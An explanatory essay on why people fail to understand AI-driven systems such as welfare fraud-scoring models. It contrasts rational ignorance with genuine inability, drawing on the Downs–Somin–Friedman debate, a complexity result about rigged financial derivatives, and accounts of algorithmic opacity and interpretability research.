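# Rational ignorance versus inability to understand complex AI-driven systems

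## Two reasons why people do not understand a system

An AI-driven system is an institution or process, such as a benefits office or a market, in which AI makes or shapes many of the decisions. People who depend on such a system often cannot explain how it works, which can happen for two reasons. Some could learn but have better uses for their time, which economists and political scientists call rational ignorance. Others could not learn enough however hard they tried. An observer may not be able to tell the two groups apart, so the difference is easiest to see in a hypothetical case where everything else is held fixed.

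Suppose a city benefits office uses an AI model to score every claim from 0 to 1. Officials investigate claims that score above a cut-off, and may request bank statements, interview the claimant or visit their home. One resident receives benefits and votes in the city's elections. She has heard about the score but could not explain why one claim scores high and another low.

The resident's ignorance could be a choice. Suppose the model uses about fifteen facts from each claim, and the city has published a guide to how much each fact counts. After twenty hours with the guide, she could explain the score to the neighbour. But she works full time, investigations are rare, and her single vote will not change how the office runs, so she spends the time on other things. Suppose instead that the model combines hundreds of facts in thousands of small steps that interact, and nobody has managed to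 write a guide that is both accurate and short enough to follow. Then she could not explain the score even after two thousand hours of study. The resident is the same in both cases, and a survey would record the same "don't know" from her.

Real benefits offices have come fairly close to each version. In 2023 Amsterdam tested a model that picked welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model used 15 features of an application and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The Dutch government keeps a public list of such models, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry explains in plain language what kinds of data the Amsterdam model used and when employees checked its advice, though not how much each item counted. Rotterdam's model, which Braun, Constantaras and colleagues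 analysed in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, passed 315 inputs through 500 decision trees. Each tree was a short chain of up to nine questions about the person, and each corrected the errors of the trees before it. Anyone can follow one tree, but keeping 500 in mind at once is much harder.

Britain is now trying something similar. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, to be reviewed for accuracy, and staff make all the decisions. In an October 2026 answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

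### Rational ignorance

Rational ignorance means not learning something because the expected benefit of knowing it is smaller than the value of the time and effort needed to learn it. The resident would mostly give up time, which is worth whatever else she would have done with it. The benefit depends on how much understanding the score could improve things for her, and how likely it is to do so. As a voter she gains very little, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. In *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that people require less information before a decision with a small effect than before one with a large effect, and that they have to do this because their time is limited.

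The philosopher Adam Gibbons points out in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical* that a person can be rationally ignorant without any view about the odds of casting a decisive vote. It is enough that she could learn, prefers other options and chooses accordingly. She may find the subject dull, or it may make her anxious. On the usual account, she must have some awareness that there is something to learn. A resident who has never heard of the score is radically ignorant, and makes no choice about whether to learn about it.

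The resident's ignorance is rational from her own point of view, but the outcome may still be bad. If every resident reasons as she does, nobody outside the office watches how it treats claimants, and all the residents may be worse off.

The choice can also change as soon as she learns that her own claim is under investigation, because the twenty hours then seem worth spending.

### Inability to understand

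A person is unable to understand a system when, given their skills and the time available, even full effort would not give them the understanding a task needs. That understanding is less than complete knowledge. Nobody knows everything about a benefits office staffed by human clerks either, yet people vote on it and win appeals against it.

A closely related idea is opacity, which means that the reasons for a system's outputs cannot be seen or followed. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) argues that opacity depends on the agent as well as the machine. He builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for whom a system is "opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t". Humphreys also had a stronger notion, for systems whose workings a given agent cannot come to know. Zednik notes that this "cannot" is practical and depends on how much time, money and computing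 power the agent has. So the claim that "the score is impossible to understand" is incomplete without details of who is trying to understand it, how long they have, and what they want to do with the answer.

One reason lies in the person trying to understand the system. A technical description that the engineer who built the model reads in an afternoon might take a resident years of study. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes this point by citing the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who counted technical illiteracy among the sources of opacity. The paper adds that even competent people can fail to understand a model because it may have more connections than any human could feasibly inspect. Officials who work with the score do not always understand the system better than claimants do. Braun and colleagues write that some agencies deploy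 risk-scoring systems without necessarily understanding them.

The most extreme cases are things that nobody currently understands. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of neural network training, the process by which a model acquires its behaviour from data. Researchers can have full access to the training procedure and still find the process opaque, which suggests that secrecy and lack of education are not the only causes. Zednik expects better analytic tools to reduce the range of what is impossible to understand, but allows that some systems may stay opaque even with the best tools.

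Where the resident's difficulty lies on this scale affects whether she can rely on someone else's understanding. If she cannot follow the score but an engineer can, she may be able to rely on the engineer's understanding through a lawyer, a newspaper or a friend with the right degree. She cannot do this if nobody can follow the score.

An official with ten minutes for each claim may be unable to understand a score that they could work out in a day. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a clinician who has the documentation for a medical AI system but no realistic chance of reading it while treating an acutely ill patient. The paper is mainly about systems that change. When engineers retrain a model, the same facts can produce a different output, and users may have no way to tell why. In the benefits office, the resident who spent twenty hours studying her score would then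 understand only last year's score. She would have to study the system again after each update that mattered, so she would have less reason to learn how it works even where she could.

It can also be hard to tell whether a lack of time is a choice or a limit. If the resident could free twenty hours by giving something else up, and prefers not to, her ignorance is a choice. If she has only until Friday to appeal and the guide takes longer than that, she faces a limit. The official's ten minutes are harder to classify. The official cannot extend them, but the office could hire more staff and has decided that it is not worth the money. The same gap in understanding can therefore be an inability for the official and a choice for the institution.

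How much the resident needs to understand depends on what she is trying to do. To vote, she might need to know only that the office uses a score, whether the office often investigates people who have done nothing wrong because of it, and which politicians are responsible for it. To appeal a decision, she needs to know which facts in her own file counted against her and whether they are correct. For example, the office may have recorded her brother as living at her address when he moved out in March. She can find and correct that error without knowing how the model treats other people.

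An auditor wants to know, for instance, whether the score wrongly flags some groups more often than others, and studying one file cannot answer that, however closely it is read. Amsterdam had chosen a type of model that prioritizes explainability, and it readily shared its code and technical documents, but Lighthouse Reports still could not check the city's conclusions from those materials. The journalists needed results for real applicants, which data protection law kept the city from sharing, so the city ran their tests itself and sent back totals.

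Repairing a model can require even more understanding, since whoever changes it has to know what else the change will do. Amsterdam's first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data, and most of that difference disappeared in testing. But when the city used the adjusted model on live applications, applicants with Dutch nationality were more likely to be wrongly flagged than those without it, and women more likely than men. The city shelved the model. Perhaps a longer effort would have found the cause. But the people working on the model had the best access to it, and it had only 15 inputs. They knew enough to explain a score but still could not predict the effects of a correction.

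Zednik makes a similar point with a bank's loan-scoring system. The teller who types in an application has to know the format for a date of birth. The back-office employee who decides on the loan has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk, and a regulator has to find out whether a foreign place of birth raises the score. Only the engineer needs to know the variables inside the model. Zednik takes these roles from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2018), which sorts the people around a machine learning system by what they do with it. Roles are convenient, but they don't separate what a person knows from what she needs to know. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Nam and colleagues, 2021) argues for describing the two separately. The resident in the benefits office example might be a software engineer, with an engineer's knowledge and a claimant's purpose. She might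 then find an appeal easy but still be unable to carry out an audit because she lacks the data.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The two causes need different remedies. Paying and equipping people to learn about a system helps only where they are able to learn enough to understand it. Gibbons compares the cases where they are not to an offer of a huge sum for playing the drums as well as Tomas Haake, a celebrated metal drummer. Many people would practise for the money, but most would never get that good. Requiring systems to be simpler, slower or easier to check can make them possible to understand, but it does little if nobody then examines them. For example, Amsterdam's register entry takes a few minutes to read, but it informs only the residents who open it.

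Both causes can also affect the same person at once. If the resident suspects that she would never understand the guide, she will expect to gain little from spending twenty hours on it and leave it unopened. That is a sensible choice given her belief, but because she never opens the guide, neither she nor anyone watching her finds out whether the belief is right.

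## Choosing not to learn, and not knowing there is anything to learn

The theory of rational ignorance comes from Anthony Downs, an American economist who applied the economics of firms and markets to elections. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), he argued that getting information takes resources, mostly time. More information is worth getting only if a person values the improvement in her decision more than the time it takes. She rarely knows either value in advance, so she has to estimate them.

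Downs left what he called "free" information out of this sum. It reaches people whether or not they look for it, through small talk with friends, a newspaper in a barber's shop, or the radio on the way to work. He concluded that a voter should seek out almost nothing more. A well-informed vote does more good than a badly informed one only if it changes who wins. In a large electorate a single vote hardly ever does, so even a little time or effort spent learning outweighs the benefit.

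### The learning rule

Downs put his rule in words, but for a choice between two options it fits in one line. Learning is worthwhile if

p × B × g > c

Here p is the chance that a person's decision settles the outcome, B is what the better outcome is worth to her, g is how much learning raises her chance of choosing correctly, and c is the cost of learning.

Suppose the city with the benefits office holds a vote on whether to keep its scoring model. The numbers that follow are invented. The better result is worth $5,000 to the resident. Spending twenty hours studying the published guide would raise her chance of picking the right side from 60 to 80 percent, so g is 0.2. Her time is worth $20 an hour, so c is $400.

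To estimate p, suppose a million other people vote, each as if by coin toss. The resident's vote decides the outcome only if the others split exactly evenly. The chance of an even split among n coin tosses is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.0008 for a million. Learning is therefore worth 0.0008 × $5,000 × 0.2, or $0.80. At $20 an hour, that justifies less than two and a half minutes with the guide.

The coin-toss assumption is also the one most favourable to her. If each of the others has a 50.1 percent chance of voting to keep the model, instead of 50, p falls to about 0.0001 and learning is worth 11 cents. At 51 percent, p is practically zero.

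Suppose the office demands $5,000 back from her and she appeals. She must choose which of two grounds to argue, and nobody else's choice can cancel hers, so p is 1. If twenty hours of study again raise her chance of choosing the right one by 0.2, they are worth $1,000, and she should study the guide. It is rational for her to stay ignorant as a voter but become informed as a claimant, even though her abilities and the model are the same in both cases.

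With these numbers, learning is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.4, which happens only in very small groups. On a panel of three, where the other two members toss coins, the resident would have the deciding vote half the time and learning would be worth $500. On a panel of five, it would be worth $375, slightly too little to justify learning.

Downs listed four reasons why a rational person might become well informed anyway. She may enjoy it, expect a very close election, want to sway other voters, or want to lobby the government. Lobbying takes far more knowledge than voting, but only a few people lobby on any one policy, so each can expect to have some effect. The people most willing to acquire that knowledge are those whose income depends on the policy. Downs thought this was why governments tend to favour producers over consumers, and his main example was tariffs. By the same reasoning,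 a company that sells scoring models to cities would closely study the rules for buying them, while most of the people the models score would not.

He also explained why voters do not create a better-informed electorate even though they would all gain from one. Each would enjoy the better policies whether or not she learned anything herself, so each leaves the learning to others. Governments usually solve such problems by compulsion, such as taxing people to pay for defence. Downs did not think this would work for knowledge, because it is hard to measure how well informed a person is, nobody agrees on how much she ought to know, and forcing her to learn would be a serious intrusion. He wrote that democracies have gone no further than making young people take civics and history at school.

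### Voters who care about other people

Many people vote with others in mind, so B should arguably include other people's gains as well as the resident's own. Suppose that the city has 50,000 claimants, that the right result is worth $5,000 to each of them, and that the resident values a dollar for a stranger at a thousandth of a dollar for herself. B rises from $5,000 to $255,000, and twenty hours of study are now worth about $41, which is about fifty times as much as before but only a tenth of the cost.

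The reply is stronger when more people stand to gain. If the right result were worth $5,000 to each of a million residents, B would be just over $5 million and learning would be worth about $800, twice what it costs. But this again assumes a coin-toss election. If the other voters lean to one side by a tenth of a percentage point, the value of learning drops to about $110. So concern for others can make it rational to study before a vote, but mainly when the vote is extremely close and matters a lot to a large part of the population.

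Ilya Somin, who defends Downs's theory, uses concern for others to explain why people vote. If one vote hardly ever matters, staying home looks as sensible as staying ignorant, yet millions of people vote. Political scientists call this the paradox of voting. In *Knowledge about Ignorance* (2006), Somin argued that it is often rational to vote but irrational to become well informed. In *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (Cato Unbound, 2013), he wrote that most people are mildly altruistic, which is enough to justify the small effort of voting but not the much larger effort of learning.

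In *Looking But Not Seeing*, the political theorist Paul Gunn quotes the formula Somin used for the value of a vote in an American presidential election: D × (300 million / 1,000) / 100 million, minus the cost of voting. D is how much better off the average person would be under the better candidate, and 300 million is roughly the population. The division by 1,000 assumes that the voter values a stranger's welfare at a thousandth of their own, and the division by 100 million reflects a one in 100 million chance of casting the decisive vote. If D is $5,000, a vote for the better candidate is worth $15 before costs, which would cover a short trip to the polling station. But studying enough to raise the voter's chance of picking that candidate by 20 percentage points would be worth only $3.

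Some economists and philosophers put the value of a vote much higher in closely fought American states. Gibbons accepts Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman's reply that the case for voting in those states holds only for a small group of people who are already unusually well placed to judge. Everyone else would still have to make the effort to get into that position.

Gunn also responds to the political economist Michael Munger, who holds that a public-spirited voter ends up about as ignorant as a selfish one because both can leave the work to other people. Gunn objects that nobody can depend on a newspaper or a party without first believing it is reliable. If that belief is wrong, the voter is ignorant by mistake rather than by choice.

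### Ignorance that nobody chose

The calculation explains the resident's ignorance only if she makes it, at least roughly. Jeffrey Friedman, the theory's best-known critic, thought hardly anybody does. Friedman, a political theorist who edited the journal *Critical Review*, debated this with Somin in *Cato Unbound*, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute.

Friedman's *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013) cites one survey in which 70 percent of American voters thought their own vote "really matters", and another in which 89 percent said influencing government policy was an important reason they had voted. In each course Friedman taught, only one or two students had ever heard that a single vote might not be decisive. People who have never thought about how unlikely their vote is to decide an election can't be staying ignorant for that reason.

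The survey answers are weaker evidence than Friedman took them to be. A person can say that her vote matters and still believe, if asked, that it is very unlikely to decide anything. Somin makes roughly this reply, pointing out that a low chance is not the same as no chance. Friedman's claim that most people have never considered the odds is harder to dismiss. As some indirect support for it, Gibbons reports that most people who decline to register to vote do not give the futility of their vote as a reason.

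Friedman called his second argument the paradox of nonrandom voting. If the resident votes to scrap the scoring model rather than tossing a coin, she must believe she knows enough to prefer that side, so she can't have deliberately learned too little, at least by her own standard. In a Pew poll in July 2012, four months before the American presidential election, 90 percent of respondents said they already knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama, and 69 percent said the same of Mitt Romney.

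In terms of the learning rule, such a voter puts g close to zero. She skips the guide because she thinks twenty hours with it would leave her opinion unchanged, not because she thinks twenty hours is too much time.

In Cato Unbound's *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior*, Friedman borrowed the term "radical ignorance" from Austrian economics to describe not knowing there is anything to learn. He argued that people have no reason to look for a fact if they do not know what it would be worth to them. He thought the most important thing voters don't know is how complex their society is. Because they think society is simple, a little information seems like plenty to them.

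Friedman and the economist Anthony Evans traced the disagreement to two ways of finding things out, which they called searching and browsing. Someone who searches, such as a shopper comparing prices for one model of washing machine, knows roughly what she is after and can estimate in advance what finding it would be worth. Someone who browses has no particular target and recognises what is valuable only when she comes across it. In Somerset Maugham's story *The Verger*, a man walks the length of a London street looking for a cigarette, finds no shop that sells them, and realises that he could open one. He could search for a cigarette but not for the business idea, because he didn't know that he lacked it. In *Entrepreneurship, discovery and search*, Teraji (2021) similarly distinguishes a lack of information from a lack of awareness.

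The learning rule is for people who are already looking for information. The resident can apply it to the guide only once she knows that the score and the guide exist. She will probably learn of them by accident, from a neighbour or a headline, which is the kind of free information that Downs set aside.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), doubted that radical ignorance is a clear idea. He asked its defenders what probability a person gives to something she doesn't know she doesn't know. If the answer is zero, evidence for the thing should make her think she is deluded, which is not how people react to news. He also asked them for a good concrete example.

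Gibbons offers an example that seems to meet the challenge. Philosophers have written a great deal about the Lockean proviso, a condition that John Locke placed on turning unowned land into private property. Most people do not know that this literature exists, so they have not decided to skip it. If they heard of it, they would not be shocked or doubt their senses, which suggests that they had never assigned its existence any probability, even zero.

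### Somin's reply

Somin agrees that some ignorance is inadvertent, but he argued on Cato Unbound that inadvertent error cannot explain why so many people go years without learning very basic facts. In 2010, two-thirds of Americans did not know that the economy had grown over the previous year, although most called the economy the most important issue in that year's election. A voter who cares most about the economy can easily see that she should know whether it is growing. Somin added that political knowledge has hardly risen in decades, despite much more schooling and the arrival of the internet, which the same people have been quick to use for shopping.

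Somin answers the paradox of nonrandom voting with his point that small decisions call for less information. He was content to call *The Hunger Games* probably the best film of 2012 without having seen most of its competitors, but he would have studied the question if he alone had to award the Oscar. Similarly, a voter who tells a pollster that she knows enough may mean enough for a vote that will almost certainly change nothing. This seems to remove the contradiction Friedman thought he had found, but it does not show that voters actually set their standards this way.

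The example of the economy is less decisive than it looks, because Somin's figure does not separate voters who had the wrong answer from voters who knew they had none. Only the second group fits his account. In Cato Unbound's *Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance* (2013), Friedman replied that a voter may have heard reports of high unemployment and concluded that the economy was shrinking. She may not know that growth and employment are different, and because she holds a false belief, she is unaware of the gap in her knowledge.

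Somin's and Friedman's theories both fit the long stagnation of political knowledge, so it doesn't settle the question either. Friedman thought the stagnation was a problem for Somin, because ignorance should fall when information gets cheaper. But the internet has reduced the price of information more than the time it takes to absorb it. And if learning is worth 80 cents to the resident, she will refuse it whether it costs $400 or $100. Friedman's voters believe they already know enough, so they would not want more information even if it were free.

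Somin and Friedman both expected that a voter would study much harder if she were put on a small committee that had to choose the next president. Somin attributed this to her greater influence, while Friedman attributed it to her need to justify her opinion to the other members. Somin replied that jurors have no duty to explain their votes, and that people also do research before buying a car or a television, when they don't need to persuade anyone.

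Friedman attributed shoppers' care to experience. Somebody who buys an unreliable car without reading the reviews learns to read them next time. People seldom learn so clearly from politics, since even specialists disagree about whether a policy failed and why. AI-driven systems may often be just as hard to learn from. A claimant can tell that officials investigated her for no good reason, but she cannot tell from her own case whether the model was at fault or she was unlucky. Experiments can help to distinguish choosing not to learn from not knowing there is anything to learn by paying people more for a right answer that they never have to defend.

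Gunn also objects that no evidence could count against Somin's theory. When voters know little, Somin says that learning about politics isn't worth the effort. When they know a lot, he compares them to sports fans, who collect facts about their team for pleasure. Gunn thinks Somin added this comparison to save the theory. That is partly unfair, since enjoyment was already on Downs's list in 1957. But the theory does predict little unless someone can say beforehand which voters will enjoy politics.

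Somin and his critics also disagreed about which kind of ignorance would be easier to cure. Somin thought inadvertent ignorance was much easier, because people need only a warning that they are missing something, as smokers once needed a warning about cigarettes. Evans and Friedman thought that incentives, the economist's usual remedy, could not affect inadvertent ignorance. Gunn agreed that radically ignorant voters would stay ignorant even if they had every reason to learn.

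Somin is probably right that a warning can do a lot to reduce ignorance of a single fact. The benefits office could print one sentence about the score on every application form, and claimants who read it would no longer be radically ignorant of the score's existence. But the sentence would not make the guide any shorter or the resident's vote more powerful. She might well decide not to study the score even after learning about it, and her radical ignorance would then become rational ignorance.

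### Gibbons's resolution

Adam Gibbons argues that both sides are right about part of the problem. He thinks ignorance of facts that people keep hearing about, such as a candidate's economic plan that colleagues discuss at work, is more likely to be rational, while ignorance of obscure matters, such as the Lockean proviso, is more likely to be radical. The same person can therefore have both kinds of ignorance about different things. Gibbons calls this division a conjecture because only evidence about real people could show how common each kind is.

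Gibbons also argues that the same ignorance can be both rational and radical, because people respond to incentives without noticing. A resident who has found over the years that politics only irritates her may stop paying attention to it, and so miss every mention of the score. Her ignorance is rational in one sense, because inattention serves her purposes, but it is also radical, because she does not know the score exists. Gibbons draws on psychological research into such unconscious responses and on the philosopher Daniel Williams, who argues that so much decision-making happens without deliberation that rationality can hardly require it.

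Whether this works depends on what counts as a choice. If rational ignorance must be a decision a person could report, then a resident who has never heard of the score hasn't made one, and her ignorance is radical but not rational. Gibbons's broader sense is reasonable, but it makes it easier to call ignorance rational and harder to test whether it is. An observer would have to show that the resident's attention changes when the rewards change, even though she couldn't say why.

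The rest of his argument, which does not depend on that point, is about payment. He argues against the usual assumptions that incentives can cure rational ignorance and that they cannot cure radical ignorance.

Payment can overcome radical ignorance because people learn from the offer that there is something to know. Suppose the city advertises $500 for any resident who passes a test on how the score works. A man who has never heard of the score now knows that it exists and exactly what learning about it is worth to him. Evans and Friedman conceded that direct payment is the easiest case in which people can know the value of information in advance, but they thought such cases were rare. Gibbons replies that, for his purposes, it is enough that somebody could make the offer.

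Payment works this way only for facts that the payer has thought to ask about. Somin prefers what he calls foot voting, in which people choose a government by moving to a place they like better. A family that moves determines its own outcome, so p is close to 1, as it was in the resident's appeal. The family also has reason to look into anything that might affect its life in the new city, including things no examiner would have put on a test. But nobody pays the family to learn any particular fact, so if it has never heard of scoring models, it will probably not ask which cities use them. Gibbons concludes that payment is better at overcoming radical ignorance and foot voting is better at encouraging a wide search, and he sees no reason a country could not use both.

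Gunn is more doubtful about foot voting, because people can misread what they see. A family may not know why one city is more pleasant than another, or whether it will stay that way. He cites research finding that people who moved between American states often went to areas with lower wages and more social problems. They may have had good reasons, but a government would find it hard to work out those reasons from their choices.

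Rational ignorance can persist even when people are paid to learn. Some people dislike a subject so much that no affordable sum would make them study it. A more serious obstacle is that the facts may be too complex to learn, just as someone offered a fortune to drum like Tomas Haake may still be unable to do it. Gibbons thinks that predicting how a new law will affect a whole society is often like this, because money removes a person's reason for not trying but she still fails. He concludes that the complexity of the facts matters more than whether people's ignorance of them is rational or radical.

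The city's test shows how much difference complexity makes. Studying for a prize of R dollars is worth R × s to a resident, where s is how much study raises her chance of passing. If the model uses about fifteen facts, twenty hours with the guide might raise that chance by 0.9. Studying for the $500 prize is then worth $450, which covers the $400 of her time. The prize would attract both the resident who had decided not to bother and the man who had never heard of the score, and most of those who studied would pass.

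Now suppose that the model combines hundreds of facts in thousands of steps, and that even 2,000 hours of study would raise her chance of passing by only 0.01. Those hours cost $40,000, so studying would make sense only if the prize were more than $4 million. If the city offered that much, about 99 in 100 people who did the work would still fail. They would no longer be rationally or radically ignorant, since they would know about the model and have good reason to understand it.

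Even with such a model, a small incentive may be enough to get a claimant to check her own file for a simple error. Gibbons also thinks paying people to work on very hard questions can be worthwhile, because it raises the chance of finding an answer and the research may turn up other useful things.

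## When complexity and opacity prevent understanding

A resident who has every reason to study the scoring model may still fail to understand it because it is complex or opaque. It is complex if she can see all its parts but cannot work out what they do together, as with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. It is opaque if she cannot see the reasons for a score, or can see them only in a form that means nothing to a person. A system can have one problem without the other, since even a one-line rule is opaque if it is kept secret.

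Finance offers an unusually exact example of complexity defeating people who had a lot of money at stake.

### What a seller can hide in a public list

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold investors a claim on the repayments. Bundling should protect buyers. A seller often knows which loans are bad, so someone who buys loans one at a time may end up with the worst of them. Mixing many loans in each CDO spreads the bad ones thinly, so they do little damage to any one CDO.

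Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, showed that this protection can fail when a seller makes many products at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank has 100,000 loans. Most are good, meaning that each defaults half the time, as in the paper, and otherwise repays $1,000. But 4,000 are bad and never repay anything. The bank knows which ones are bad, while buyers know only roughly how many there are. The bank packs the loans into 1,000 products of 100 loans each. A product pays $35,000 unless more than 65 of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing, and the bank keeps whatever is left over.

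If there were no bad loans, about one product in 1,000 would fail. If the bank shuffles the loans honestly, each product gets about four bad ones, three or four products fail, and the buyers together lose less than $100,000. But the bank could put 40 bad loans into each of 100 products. Those products would average 70 defaults each, about 88 of the 100 would fail, and the buyers would lose about $3.1 million. The bad loans would have cost them $2 million if they had bought all the loans directly, so bundling has increased their loss.

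The trick works because the number of defaults in a large bundle is predictable. Among 100 good loans, usually between about 45 and 55 default, so a few dozen bad loans are enough to push a product over the limit. In general, the seller of a product with D loans needs only about √D bad ones to substantially change the product's chance of failing.

Arora and colleagues assume that the contents of every product are public. Buyers know that loans come in groups, such as mortgages in New Jersey to people with similar credit scores, and that each group is good or bad as a whole, but they do not know which loans are bad. Rigging makes some groups appear together in the same products more often than they would by chance. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of groups for such a cluster. If she found none, she would know the products were safe without learning which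 loans were bad.

Real buyers cannot do this, because if the 100,000 loans form 4,000 groups of 25, and 160 of those groups are bad, there are about 10^290 ways to pick 160 groups out of 4,000. In this small example, a simple count of pairs would expose the bad groups, since they appear together about ten times as often as chance predicts. A more careful seller would rig fewer products and scatter the rest of the bad loans, so that the cluster looks like ordinary variation.

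The paper measures the damage as the "lemon cost", which is the expected payout with no bad loans minus the expected payout when the seller places the bad loans where they do the most harm. The table leaves out constant factors. N is the number of loan groups, M is the number of products, D is the number of loans in each product, and n is the amount a buyer who bought all the loans directly would lose to the bad ones.

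| Product | Cost if honestly mixed | Cost with a hidden trap |
|---|---|---|
| Pays all or nothing | n × N/(M√D) | n × √(N/M) |
| Pays senior investors first | n × N/(MD) | n × √(N/(MD)) |

In both rows, the trap multiplies the cost by √(MD/N), the square root of the number of loans in each group. Only the all-or-nothing product can leave buyers worse off than buying the loans directly, and it does so when there are more groups than products. Most real CDOs were the other kind, in which junior investors absorb the first losses and senior investors receive what remains. A hidden trap in one of these costs senior investors more than honest mixing would, but less than n.

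### The assumption behind the result

The buyer's problem can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every product and every loan group, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a group. A trap is a cluster of dots with more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call the search for such a cluster the densest subgraph problem. Arora and colleagues assume that if the cluster is faint enough, no efficient program can tell a rigged graph from a random one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, rather than multiplying with every item added.

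The seller has the easier job because hiding something can be much easier than finding it. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 takes a minute with a pencil, but recovering the two factors from the answer takes far longer. If the answer has 1,000 digits, the person who did the multiplication knows the factors, but nobody else has a practical way to find them. The paper describes a contract whose payout depends on the last digit of one of those factors, which an unsophisticated seller could price but Goldman Sachs could not.

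Nobody has proved the densest subgraph assumption. It was consistent with the best algorithms known when the paper appeared, and cryptographers had suggested basing cryptography on a similar assumption. Arora and colleagues chose nearly the strongest version those algorithms allowed and acknowledged that better algorithms would reduce the losses a seller could hide.

Mike Trick, an operations researcher, objected that computers can often solve problems that are hard in theory. A problem counts as hard if its worst cases are hard, but those that come up in practice may be much easier. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a blog post about the paper, replied that the paper's assumption concerns typical examples, in which the products are random apart from the planted cluster, rather than worst cases. That answers Trick's general point but leaves open whether real portfolios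 were large and random enough for a trap to stay hidden.

The result is also weak evidence about the crisis itself, since it shows that sellers could have cheated in this way, not that any did. Other economists blame risk models in which small errors produced large pricing mistakes. Arora and colleagues concede that a historical test would be difficult because there is no public record of a firm's derivative trades. In some versions of their model, buyers could not prove tampering even after losing their money.

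A buyer who knows she can't check the products can still protect herself by paying only what a rigged one would be worth. But then an honest seller gets too little and has no direct way to prove that the products aren't rigged. The paper describes a way to design tamperproof products in its simple setting, which requires nothing more of the buyer.

If the assumption holds, extra motivation would not help the buyer either. An investment bank already has skilled staff, fast computers and a great deal to lose. In the learning rule from the previous section, B is very large, but the cost c of finding the trap exceeds anyone's resources.

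An auditor at the benefits office might face a milder version of this problem. If she suspects that the model is unfair to single mothers, she can compare their scores with other people's in an afternoon. Checking whether it is unfair to any group at all is a much bigger search, because there are about 2 × 10^18 ways to choose ten of Rotterdam's 315 inputs, and each choice defines many groups. The derivatives result does not show that her search is hopeless, because nobody designed the unfairness to evade detection. Good statistical shortcuts may find most of it.

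### Opaque now, or opaque to any human

Paul Humphreys defined epistemic opacity relative to a particular person and time. He had in mind computer simulations, which take too many steps for a person to follow. He called a process essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know everything about it that matters for judging its result.

Amsterdam's model would be opaque to the resident when she first heard of it, but might not be after she studied a full guide. A simulation that takes ten billion steps would be essentially opaque to every human, because checking one step a second would take more than 300 years. The trap hidden in the derivatives is harder still, because a computer can easily get through ten billion steps but would not help a person find the trap if the densest subgraph assumption is right.

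Humphreys set a high standard by requiring knowledge of every relevant element, and most tasks need much less. So even though no human can follow a whole model, people may still understand it well enough for what they want to do.

### Secrecy, training and machine learning itself

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell identifies three sources of opacity. Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret, or people may lack the technical training to read it. The third source is machine learning itself, because training produces a way of combining large numbers of inputs that need not resemble human reasoning. Her example is a network that reads handwritten digits. A person might explain an 8 as two closed loops, but the network does not divide the task into loops and bars, so its inner workings contain no such explanation.

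Each of these could keep the resident at the benefits office from understanding her score. Suppose first that the model uses fifteen facts but the city refuses to publish them. She cannot explain her score however hard she tries, even though the model is simple enough for her to understand. A court order or a new mayor could quickly solve the problem by getting the facts published.

Suppose next that the city publishes the model as computer code, which she cannot read. A programming course would teach her to read it, or an engineer could explain it to her. If she does not have time for either before her appeal is due, she is limited by her schooling and her deadline, because someone else can understand the model now and she could learn to later.

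Only opacity that comes from machine learning itself would remain after both disclosure and teaching, so it causes inability to understand in the strict sense. If the city published everything and the resident trained as an engineer, she might still find hundreds of thousands of numbers that produce the right scores but correspond to nothing she could put into words.

The distinction matters in practice because the three are easy to confuse. An office that does not want to publish its model can say that nobody would understand it anyway, and outsiders cannot test that claim without seeing the model.

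### Experts with every reason to learn

The best evidence of strict inability comes from people who have full access and the right training. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read every number inside them and have strong commercial reasons to understand what the numbers do. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of models. Yet in late 2025 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's website for such research, still described it as a surprising fact that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

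Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. Language models process text as long lists of numbers called activations. Early researchers hoped that each unit, or neuron, would represent one recognisable thing, but many seemed not to. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons for every concept uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers who accepted this had to separate the concepts before they could study the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that approximates the activations as combinations of cleaner features.

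In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described near-complete success as still "far out of reach". Researchers' approximations of networks contained persistent errors. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts compensated, which made their experiments harder to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long tasks with outside tools, so there was more behaviour to explain.

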